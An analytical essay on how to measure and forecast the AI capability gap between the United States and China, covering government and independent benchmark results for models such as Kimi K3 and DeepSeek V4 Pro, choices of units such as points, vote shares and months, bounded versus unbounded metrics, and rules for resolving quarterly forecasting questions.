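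The government test measures something narrower. UK AISI and CAISI rated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, but rated the other models on more tasks in more areas. Kimi K3 scored 32% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 24%. If the 41 tasks are independent and pass-or-fail, the margin of error around 32% is about 14 percentage points either way, so the order of those two models is uncertain. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap to the American models, because Kimi K3 reached the benchmark's hardest milestone in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

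The government testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. In Moonshot AI's table, Fable 5's score was measured with safeguards on and includes the fallback model's answers. Both choices are defensible. The government test is closer to measuring what a developer has built, while Moonshot AI's is closer to measuring what a customer can use, so a forecasting question's criteria should state which one counts.

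Scores also depend on how much computing effort a model uses. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's benchmark scores all come from its maximum effort setting, and that it typically uses many more tokens (the small units of text that models process) than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests. He expects it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 in every general comparison here, including Moonshot AI's own. The measures disagree more about Claude Opus 4.8, which Kimi K3 beats easily in Moonshot AI's table, roughly matches on Artificial Analysis and probably trails on Epoch's index. The July headlines about a Chinese lead depended on the front-end coding result. A forecaster asked about the top model overall had much less reason to expect China to win.

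### DeepSeek V4 Pro and private tests

Three months earlier, another Chinese model had caused a disagreement between its developer and the US government. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table shows the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro and two American models solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
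| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 71 | 46 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 81 | 79 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44 | 78 | 60 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 79 | 72 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 96 | 91 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46 | 79 | 63 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 100 | 92 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
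| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 99 | 94 |
| All five | CAISI's rating | 800 | 1,260 | 999 |

GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model performed like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

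Almost all of this disagreement comes from three benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 16 points lower than Opus 4.6 on those three but slightly higher on the other six, much as DeepSeek's figures implied.

The weighting enlarges the effect. The domains count equally, so the only cybersecurity benchmark and the only reasoning benchmark each get 20% of the weight, while each mathematics test gets less than 7%. The three benchmarks on which DeepSeek does worst carry half of the total weight. In plain percentages, DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 14 points if all nine benchmarks count equally and by 20 points if all domains do. Without those three benchmarks, the average difference is 4 points.

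CAISI built two of the three benchmarks, and PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot look for faulty tasks, repeat the test or check whether the settings suit some models better than others. Critics can also object that CAISI belongs to the government of one of the countries being compared. It is part of the US Commerce Department, which promised in NIST's announcement of an earlier DeepSeek evaluation to "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". DeepSeek's 32% in cybersecurity, one of the decisive scores, was also partly an estimate, because CAISI inferred it from a subset of the tasks.

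The case for private tests is that developers can train for public ones. A model may have seen the questions and answers during training, or been trained on very similar tasks. Either way, the score overstates what the model can do on other tasks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively to benchmarks. Since China's leading models are mostly open-weight, an index that relies on public tests could understate the American lead.

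CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, supplied the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 points below Opus 4.6.

DeepSeek's larger deficit on private tests could have causes other than training for the public ones. Most of the public tests in the table are close to saturation, so they have little room to show a gap. SWE-bench Verified (public) and PortBench (private) allow a fairer comparison because both cover software engineering. GPT-5.5's odds of success are 1.5 times DeepSeek's on the public test and about 4.5 times on the private one. Saturation alone is unlikely to produce that difference. But PortBench tests a different kind of work, translating programs into other programming languages, and DeepSeek's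 model may be worse at that.

The best check on CAISI is a measure that someone else compiles. In Epoch AI's summer data, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.7, close to GPT-5 at 150.0 and below Opus 4.6 at 155.6. CAISI also places DeepSeek V4 Pro beside GPT-5, and this agreement is a good reason to trust CAISI's placement even without access to PortBench.

Other results also count against the idea that evaluators simply favour their own country's models. CAISI (2025) reported that an earlier Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 93.1% on a mathematics test, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5, though it scored only 40.0% on a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%. According to Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured*, the Chinese organisation SuperCLUE found an American lead of 8.19% in 2024, after OpenAI released o1-preview.

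An unverifiable test is risky for a forecasting question even if the tester is honest, because forecasters cannot tell whether a surprising result reflects the model or a mistake. Stanford HAI describes a proposal that would keep the advantages of secrecy without leaving one government in charge. A community of testers would supervise exams in a secure environment, keep replacing the questions and delay publishing the results.

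### How much the method and the tester matter

Sam Donahue tried to measure these effects in *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project for SPAR, an AI safety research fellowship. The project used three data sources covering 447 models and 291 benchmarks. Every method put the United States ahead as of February 2026, but the estimated lead ranged from 1.4% to 6.8%.

The project also compared developers' own scores with independent scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). An error of that size could erase or double a typical gap between the two countries. If one country's score comes from a developer and the other's from an independent tester, the difference may reflect who ran the test more than how capable the models are. A question writer can avoid this by taking every score from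 the same tester.

SPAR found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers in how much they overstated their scores (p = 0.29). If the two groups were the same, chance would still produce a difference at least this large 29% of the time. This is weak evidence that they are the same, because the comparison uses only 194 pairs of scores out of some 130,000 possible combinations of model and benchmark, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of that size.

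The result also doesn't settle the dispute over private tests. If a developer has trained a model on a public benchmark, the model will score well whoever runs the test, so the two scores will agree. Detecting this inflation requires questions the developer has never seen, of the same type and difficulty as the benchmark's.

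## Turning scores into a lead: points, percentages and months

Once a question writer has chosen a measure, the country whose model scores highest is ahead. Questions about the size of a lead, or whether it is shrinking, also need a unit, because the same gap in scores can sound trivial as a percentage and substantial in months.

### Percentages of an arbitrary scale

Stanford HAI's finding that the gap has "effectively closed" is based on an American lead of 2.7%. To get that figure, Stanford HAI divided the 39-point gap between the best American and Chinese models in Arena's March 2026 ratings by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. But the zero point on Arena's scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 to every rating would change the percentage without making any model better or worse.

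| Change to every rating | Leader | Follower | Lead in points | Lead in per cent | Leader's chance of winning a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 39 | 8.4% | 56% |
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 39 | 1.6% | 56% |

The denominator of a percentage lead can also vary. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point lead of closed models over open-weight ones as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, probably because 49 is 3.3% of the higher rating and 3.4% of the lower.

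The chance of winning a vote expresses the lead better than points do, because it describes something that happens on the platform. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 trailed the best American model by 5 points, which gave the American model an expected 50.7% of the votes between the two. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model by 174 points, which gave GPT-4 an expected 73%.

Whether 56% is a large lead is a matter of judgement. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* says the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat its rivals "by a wide margin" on Arena's front-end coding test, where it scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631. That 48-point lead gives Kimi K3 about 57% of the votes against Fable 5. Almost the same advantage is treated as a closed gap when an American model has it.

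Percentages from different measures are not comparable. China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had put the American lead at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The same article cites Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7%, which was the Arena gap in March. Bloomberg's figure was probably still 9% or more that month, so the two measures cannot be on the same scale, and their similar results don't confirm each other. The fall from 15% to 3% may be real, but the 3% is hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

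Epoch AI's index also has an arbitrary zero, and the size of a point has changed. In October 2025, Epoch AI described 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in its December data that gap is 3.2 points.

### What a gap in months measures

A lead measured in months doesn't depend on where the scale puts zero, because it compares release dates. Adding 1,000 to every score, or stretching the scale in any way that keeps the models in order, doesn't change those dates.

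Analysts can measure a gap in months backward or forward. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current score. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, illustrates both with one pair of models. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and passed certain scores on several benchmarks. DeepSeek R1 passed the same scores on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. Those 4.3 months were the forward-looking gap in September and the backward-looking gap in January. Nobody could have known the figure in September, so most published estimates are backward-looking.

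If both countries improve at a steady pace, the two gaps have a simple relationship. Let *G* be the gap in points, *u* the leader's pace and *v* the follower's pace, both in points per month. Then

backward-looking gap = G/u

forward-looking gap = G/v

Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 1.5 points a month, while the follower gains 1. The backward-looking gap is four months, because the leader had the follower's current score four months ago. The forward-looking gap is six months, because the follower needs that long to reach the leader's current score. The two gaps are equal only if both countries improve at the same rate. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones, which implies that the frontier was rising by about two points a month.

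The backward-looking gap excludes any progress the leader has made since it passed the follower's level. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, but the gap would still have been 3.4 months if it had scored 90.

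This matters when people use a backward-looking figure to plan ahead. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. It treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download today's strongest abilities. But the time defenders will have is a forward-looking gap. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they take longer to do so than the measured gap, defenders will have more time to prepare.

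### Three ways to compute the backward-looking gap

The leader rarely has a model with exactly the follower's score. Suppose the follower releases a model with score *S* on date *D*. The leader's last record below *S* was s₁, set by a model released on date T₁. Its first model at or above *S* scored s₂ and was released on date T₂.

1. Nearest models. The gap is at least D − T₂ and at most D − T₁. This needs no assumption about progress between releases, but it treats the scores as exact. A small error in *S* can move the follower past one of the leader's models and shift the whole range.

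2. Interpolation. The method assumes that the leader improved steadily between its two releases, so it reached *S* on the date T = T₁ + (T₂ − T₁)(S − s₁)/(s₂ − s₁), and the gap is D − T. The single figure looks precise but hides the possibility that the leader's progress came in one jump.

3. Fitted trend lines. The analyst fits a line or curve to each country's record scores over time and measures the horizontal distance between the two. CAISI used least-squares lines of this kind for its estimate of eight months. Trend lines reduce the influence of any single release and show whether the gap is growing. They also hide a real break in the trend, and the result depends on the shape of the curve.

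To measure the gap on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and counts the time since the best American model was last no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The mean gap since 2023 is seven months. The largest, 14 months, was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The gap usually grows by a day for each day that China releases nothing better, and it can fall by months when a strong Chinese model appears.

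A small change in the one-point tolerance can change the lead by months. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, had 145.28 points, and OpenAI's o3, from April of that year, had 146.76. Because the difference was 1.48 points, o3 counted as better and China was 8.5 months behind. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, o3 would have counted as equal and the gap would have been about six months. The confidence interval for Qwen3-Max alone was more than 13 points wide, so it was impossible to tell from the data which tolerance gave the more accurate answer.

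*How far behind are open models* uses individual benchmarks instead of an index. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each one. Across 17 benchmarks, the gap was eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Since mid-2024, the results were nearly the same when only Chinese open-weight models were counted. The first model to pass a threshold has often had some luck, so this method favours whichever side has had more models tested.

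### Kimi K3 in months

Axios reported that before Kimi K3 came out, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. In July 2026, scaling01 recalculated the gap on two indices, using all three methods. In the table, Fable 5's score of 60 comes from *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, and its score of 160 comes from scaling01.

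| | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's score | 57 | 155.5 (scaling01's estimate) |
| Claude Fable 5's score | 60 | 160 |
| Kimi K3's deficit in points | 3 | 4.5 |
| Deficit as a share of Kimi K3's score | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| Backward-looking gap, nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Backward-looking gap, interpolated | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
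| Backward-looking gap, trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Where the trends lead | China overtakes in late 2027 | China does not catch up |

The index with the larger percentage gap has the smaller gap in months, so an American lead of "around 3 percent" and one of up to nine months, both reported in the press that autumn, need not conflict. On Epoch's index, a gap of 2.9% corresponded to about five months.

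The American models closest in score to Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index were Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days before it, and Fable 5, released 37 days before. The trend lines give nearly twice the interpolated gap because Kimi K3 scored well above the earlier Chinese trend. Which estimate is better depends on whether later Chinese models stay above that trend, which would favor the interpolated gap, or fall back to it.

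On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, but so close to GPT-5.3-Codex that a slightly lower score, easily within the 90% interval, would have put it behind that model. The range for its lag would then have started at 5.3 months instead of ending there. thezvi notes that the estimate is exactly on the Chinese trend line, so this time the trend method was not penalising an unusually strong model.

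The forward-looking gap is longer. scaling01 took Claude Mythos Preview as the American frontier, gave it a score of 161 and extended the Chinese trend, which reaches that score on 7 March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and less than eight months after Kimi K3's launch. The trends for individual developers are steeper, with Moonshot AI's reaching 161 on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai's on 31 December, which makes the gap less than nine months.

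These results differ in how much they depend on scaling01's estimates. On the Artificial Analysis index, he used published scores and chose only the shape of the trend curves. On Epoch's index, the backward-looking gap depends on his estimate for Kimi K3. The forward-looking gap depends on the Chinese trend continuing and on a score for Mythos Preview that Epoch AI had not published. He estimated that score by converting it from Anthropic's version of the index, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. Two other people's conversions gave 161 and 161.5.

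He calculated his interval for the forward-looking gap, 8.7 to 14.4 months, as if the score of 161 were certain. At Moonshot AI's pace of 13.8 points a year, each point takes 0.87 months, so a true score of 158 would shorten the gap by 2.6 months and one of 166 would lengthen it by 4.3. The starting date is also uncertain, because Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Eleven months is a reasonable central guess, but the margin of error is much wider than the published interval.

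### Metrics with a ceiling and metrics without one

The two indices also disagree about whether China will catch up. One possible reason is that the Artificial Analysis index cannot exceed 100, while Epoch's has no upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out when a lead in computing power produces a lasting lead in measured performance. It treats performance *P* as a smooth function of effective training compute *C* that never falls as *C* rises. *C* is the computing power used for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data.

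Two developers start with the same compute, C₀. One multiplies it by *b* every year and the other by a smaller factor *a*, which is still greater than 1. Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if, for every such pair of factors and every starting point,

lim (t→∞) [P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)] = 0

The gap then closes in the long run, even though the gap in compute keeps growing. Every other metric is called "mighty". The names come from the idea that "meek" models, trained on a fixed budget, might inherit the earth.

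Every bounded metric is meek because both developers keep moving towards the same ceiling, though the slower one takes longer.

Unbounded metrics can be of either kind, and the dividing line is log log C. Taking the logarithm of the two compute levels gives t log b + log C₀ and t log a + log C₀, and the difference between these grows every year. Taking the logarithm again makes the difference approach a constant, log(log b/log a). So a metric that rises in step with log log C keeps a fixed gap forever. An unbounded metric is meek only if it rises more slowly, which means that

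lim (C→∞) P(C)/(log log C) = 0

The square root of log log C, which grows extremely slowly, is one example. In practice, then, an unbounded metric is nearly always mighty. The theorem also requires that the metric's growth relative to log log C eventually either rises steadily or falls steadily. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the classification stays the same if both developers' compute grows only as a power of time instead of exponentially.

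Benchmark accuracy is bounded, but a close relative of it is not. Suppose that a correct answer requires *T* tokens in a row to be right, and that the model's average loss per token, a measure of its prediction error, falls with compute as AC^(−α). Then

accuracy = exp(−ATC^(−α))

When errors are rare, the error rate ε is about ATC^(−α), so

log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − log(AT)

Accuracy is a meek metric because it can never exceed 100%. The quantity log(1/ε), sometimes called the number of nines of reliability, counts the orders of magnitude by which a model's error rate has fallen. It is a mighty metric because it rises with log C, far faster than log log C. Improvement is slow on either metric. Under a standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute (α of about 0.154).

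Other familiar measures also differ in whether they have a ceiling. A chess engine's Elo rating can keep rising with compute, but its win rate against a human champion cannot exceed 100%, and engines running on cheap smartphones are already close to that. The length of task that a model can complete at a fixed success rate also has no ceiling. If a task of *n* steps succeeds only when every step does, and each step fails with probability ε, the longest *n* the model can manage is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

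### Two compute paths

Fogelson and colleagues estimate that each year hardware becomes 1.36 times as efficient, better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8, and frontier developers triple their spending. The effective compute of a developer on a fixed budget grows only through the first two gains, by a factor of 1.36 × 2.8 = 3.8 a year, while a frontier developer's grows through all three, by a factor of 11.4.

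Suppose both start at 50% accuracy on some benchmark. With α at 0.154 and *C* measured relative to the starting level, accuracy is 0.5 raised to the power C^(−0.154). After ten years, the fixed budget provides about 630,000 times the original effective compute. Raising that to the power −0.154 gives 0.128, and 0.5 to the power 0.128 is 91.5%. The frontier developer has 37 billion times the original compute and reaches 98.4%.

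| Years | Accuracy, fixed budget | Accuracy, frontier | Gap in percentage points | Fixed-budget errors per frontier error | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 63.2% | 72.1% | 8.9 | 1.3 | 11 |
| 5 | 78.0% | 89.9% | 11.9 | 2.2 | 27 |
| 10 | 91.5% | 98.4% | 6.9 | 5.2 | 54 |
| 20 | 98.9% | 99.96% | 1.1 | 29 | 108 |

The gap in accuracy grows for the first four or five years and then shrinks towards zero. Over the same 20 years, the error ratio rises to 29 and the gap in months to 108. The gap in months follows from the growth rates. Since log 3.8 is 0.55 times log 11.4, the fixed-budget developer takes *t* years to reach the level the frontier developer reached in 0.55*t* years. The gap in months is the same whether the analyst dates it by accuracy or by errors, because both put the models in the same order.

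Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips only delay a rival if the ability that matters is bounded and the rival's compute keeps growing exponentially. If the ability is unbounded, the controls can sustain a lasting gap. The theorem covers any two countries whose compute grows at different rates, so it can apply to China even though China is not a fixed-budget developer.

This result applies to the long run, but quarterly questions usually cover a year or two. In the example, a forecaster who relied on convergence would have been wrong about the direction of the accuracy gap for the first four years. The calculation also assumes that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms, and the gap would take longer to close if frontier developers kept theirs secret. Flawed questions in real benchmarks also limit how useful the error ratio is. Stanford HAI cites a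 review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, ranging from 2% to 42% of the questions. Once a model makes fewer mistakes than there are in the answer key, a further fall in its error rate is little evidence of how capable it is.

A ceiling on scores probably doesn't explain all of China's recent gains on the Artificial Analysis index. To remove the compression near the top of the scale, scaling01 used a logit transformation, which replaces a score *p* with log(p/(1 − p)). Moonshot AI and Z.ai still had faster peak rates of progress than the American developers. He suggests several other causes, including distillation and how easily developers can train for the abilities this index tests.

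### When the leader changes

Converting a single score to another unit cannot change which country leads, as long as the conversion preserves the models' ranking. This holds for conversions to the error rate, the odds of success or the expected share of votes. The conversion can change how large the lead looks and, as the two compute paths show, whether it seems to be growing or shrinking.

Converting scores before averaging them can change which model leads. Suppose model A scores 99% and 60% on two benchmarks, and model B scores 90% and 70%. B leads on average accuracy, by 80% to 79.5%. If the index instead averages the logarithms of the error rates, A leads, with a geometric mean error rate of 6.3% to B's 17.3%. The conversion changes how much each benchmark counts, so the result is effectively a new measure. A country can also lead on the latest scores because of one exceptional model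 while its trend line is still behind.

Scores for different abilities can't be converted into one another, and switching between them can reverse the order. Kimi K3 led Fable 5 by 48 points in front-end coding, but The Decoder reports that it solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where some American models came close to 90%.

Using a different measure often changes only the size of the lead. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, four months on AISI's short cyber tasks and nearly seven on AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a cyber version of Epoch's index. A question about who leads would have resolved the same way on all of these tests, but a question about whether the gap exceeds five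 months would not.

### Matching the unit to the question

| What the reader wants to know | Suitable unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is ahead? | None; the order is enough | A tiny lead counts as much as a large one |
| Would users notice the difference? | Expected share of votes | Depends on who votes and on what |
| Can the follower's model do a particular job? | Accuracy against a fixed threshold | Stops separating models near 100% |
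| Can models work for long periods without supervision? | Error ratio or task length | Needs tests with very few faulty questions |
| How far behind is the follower today? | Backward-looking months | Ignores the leader's newest models |
| How long will the leader's advantage last? | Forward-looking months | Unknown until the follower arrives |

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice between accuracy and task length with two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right more often between checks. As models approach 100% accuracy, this engineer gains less and less from paying for the best one. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks and will keep noticing the difference between the best model and the rest.

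Percentages of Arena or Epoch scores suit none of these purposes. Writers should state margins on either scale in points.

Converging scores are also weak evidence about which country will rank first. Fogelson and colleagues call a ranking a positional metric, meaning that even a tiny advantage takes the whole reward. In the example above, the models are about one percentage point apart after 20 years, but the frontier developer still wins every snapshot unless measurement error changes the order. A forecaster can therefore expect the accuracy gap between the United States and China to disappear and, without contradiction, give China a low chance of taking the lead.

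Forecasts of future gaps work best as questions about a date, such as when a developer based in China will first have a model that scores at least 161 on Epoch's index. Such a question must include an answer for the case where no model reaches that score before the resolution date. Leaving those cases out would make the average gap look too short, because only the gaps that closed quickly would count.

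## Fixing the quarterly snapshots: dates, eligible models and nationality

Frontier scores rise in jumps. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, the world's best score was 150.0 in August (GPT-5) and 150.3 in October (GPT-5 Pro), before Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 154.0 in a single day in November. The leading country can change from one day to the next, so a question about who leads needs dates fixed in advance.

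Kimi K3 shows how much the timing of a release matters. It scored slightly above Claude Opus 4.8 (released 28 May 2026) and below Claude Fable 5 (released 9 June) on the Artificial Analysis index. If Moonshot AI had released it in the first week of June instead of on 16 July, China would have led the index for a few days. That lead would not have appeared in the snapshots on 31 March or 30 June.

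Quarterly comparisons already exist. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) found that the American lead had shrunk from more than a year to less than three months. But the second quarter lasts 91 days, and a question writer has to reduce them to one result.

### Four ways to score a quarter

Suppose country A's best model scores 100 in January, 100 in February and 106 in March, while country B's scores 102, 103 and 103.

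| Rule | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the last day | 106 | 103 | A |
| Average over the quarter | 102 | 102.7 | B |
| Months led | 1 | 2 | B |
| Highest score in the quarter | 106 | 103 | A |

The last-day rule is the simplest because it needs only one stored file per quarter, but a release on the final afternoon can decide the result. Counting months reduces that risk but ignores the size of the lead. The average reflects the size of the lead. For example, if A's March model had scored 109, A would have won on the average (103 to 102.7) despite leading for only one month. The average also assumes that a one-point gap means the same everywhere on the scale, while the other three rules need only the order of the scores.

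Using a country's highest score during the quarter usually gives the same answer as using its best score on the last day, because a country's best score stands until a better model replaces it. The two rules can differ if scores change after release, as Arena's ratings do, or if a model leaves the market. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), the Japanese bank's summary of Arena's rankings, mentions governments' use of export controls on selected models. If such controls removed a model in mid-June, it would count towards the quarter's highest score but could be missing on 30 June.

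A question that covers a year needs a second rule to combine the quarters. If B leads the first two quarters and A the last two, B has led in at least one quarter and in two in a row, but not in most quarters or in the last one. The choice of rule greatly affects the probability. Suppose B has a 20% chance of leading in each of four quarters, and the quarters are independent. B then has about a 59% chance of leading in at least one quarter, but about a 3% chance of leading in most of them.

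| What B must do | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lead in any quarter | 59% |
| Lead in the last quarter | 20% |
| Lead in two quarters in a row | 10% |
| Lead in most quarters (three or four) | 3% |

Real quarters are not independent, since a model that leads in March often still leads in June. If the first-quarter leader always kept the lead through the year, all four probabilities would be 20%. Real quarters fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, so a forecaster needs to estimate how long leads last as well as who is likely to take the lead.

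### The Bloomberg Intelligence series

Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, has produced one of the few monthly series on the gap. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported an American lead of 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October the lead was about 3%.

The October figure comes from LiveBench, a test that scores models' answers to questions, puzzles and tasks. *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the Bloomberg story, gives scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. The gap is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. The May and June figures probably come from LiveBench too, because the July reports also cited its ranking, but they gave no scores.

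The 3% figure compares two models on a single benchmark, LiveBench. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in the world on it, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. V4.1 Flash may not be China's best model, since China Daily noted that some models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI scored above DeepSeek's on Artificial Analysis's composite tests. The percentage is easier to interpret than one based on Arena ratings because a LiveBench score of zero means no marks. The gap is larger when measured by marks missed, because DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, a difference of about 14%.

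The choice of rule can change how a question about the size of the gap in this series resolves. A question asking whether the second-quarter gap would be below 7% would resolve Yes on the June figure. It would very probably resolve No on the quarterly average, because that average could be below 7% only if April's gap was under 6%, and gaps had been between 10% and 15% for a year. A question about which country led would resolve the same way under every rule, because the United States was ahead throughout.

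Publication dates can also mislead. The 6% figure is for June, so it cannot include Kimi K3. But it was published on 23 July, a week after Kimi K3 came out, and press reports discussed the two together.

### Has a Chinese model been first on Arena?

Published accounts disagree about which country's models have held first place on Arena. Stanford HAI says the two countries have traded the top spot in performance rankings several times since early 2025. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, a mid-2026 page tracking a prediction, says Chinese models had reached the top five of Arena's overall leaderboard but none had taken and held first place.

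Dated records favour State of AI. They include the figures from Stanford HAI and MUFG, and an unofficial copy of Arena's table from June 2025 in Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*.

| Date | First place | Best Chinese model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI's o1 (1,405) | DeepSeek-R1 (1,400) | Stanford HAI |
| 12 June 2025 | A Google model (1,478) | Outside the top six | Cherry AI |
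| July 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Outside the top five | MUFG |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) | ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1,464) | Stanford HAI |
| 23 July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 (tenth) | MUFG |

An American model is first on all five dates, so the printed scores don't show the countries trading first place several times. Stanford HAI's descriptions of February 2025 are also inconsistent. One says DeepSeek-R1 "briefly matched" the top American model, and another says DeepSeek "matched and surpassed" the top American systems. The scores put R1 five points behind, which is close enough for "matched" to be reasonable but contradicts "surpassed".

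China could have led for a few days or weeks between the five dates. Arena publishes its full history as a dataset, which could show whether China did. For text, the dataset has separate series with and without the style adjustment, and the result could depend on which one is used.

State of AI also sets three conditions for saying that China has taken the lead: a Chinese model must rank first on a broad leaderboard, its lead must still be visible after routine updates, and the lead must be strong enough to change practitioners' perceptions. A question writer could turn the second condition into a rule that a Chinese model must be first in two consecutive snapshots, but the third would fail the clairvoyance test.

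### Which models count

A model can have several start dates. Epoch AI's data give OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. The snapshots for 31 December and 31 March would both include o3 if announcements count, but neither would if the public must be able to use the model. Open-weight models can have a separate date for the release of their weights. Kimi K3 was available on 16 July, but Axios reported that Moonshot AI planned to release the weights on 27 July. If a similar delay spanned the end of a quarter, the model would enter one snapshot under a rule for all models, but not until the next under a rule for open-weight models only.

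The gap in months between Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Chinese models depends on the start date used. In scaling01's projection, Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on 7 March 2027.

| Start of the American lead | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees can use Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 12.4 months |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 11.0 months |
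| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 9 June 2026 | 8.9 months |

The last figure is slightly too high, because Fable 5 scored 160 and the Chinese trend reaches that score a little sooner. The first is too high because it runs from internal use in the United States to public release in China, although employees of Chinese developers presumably also use models before launch. The writer can choose either event but should use the same one for both countries.

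Leaving internal models out of the snapshots can understate what a country has built. In July scaling01 argued that nobody would be talking about China catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, which he presumed had finished training. He also suggested that more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the American lead. Arena's dated *Leaderboard Changelog* shows both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on Arena by 5 September, so he was probably right that the models were close to ready.

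Outsiders can rarely test internal models, so a question that includes them depends on what developers choose to disclose. Epoch AI has an "Unreleased" category, but its entry for Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician has no index score. Restricted releases fall between internal and public models. A question writer can admit them if the source publishes a score, or require that any member of the public can sign up, which is easier to check.

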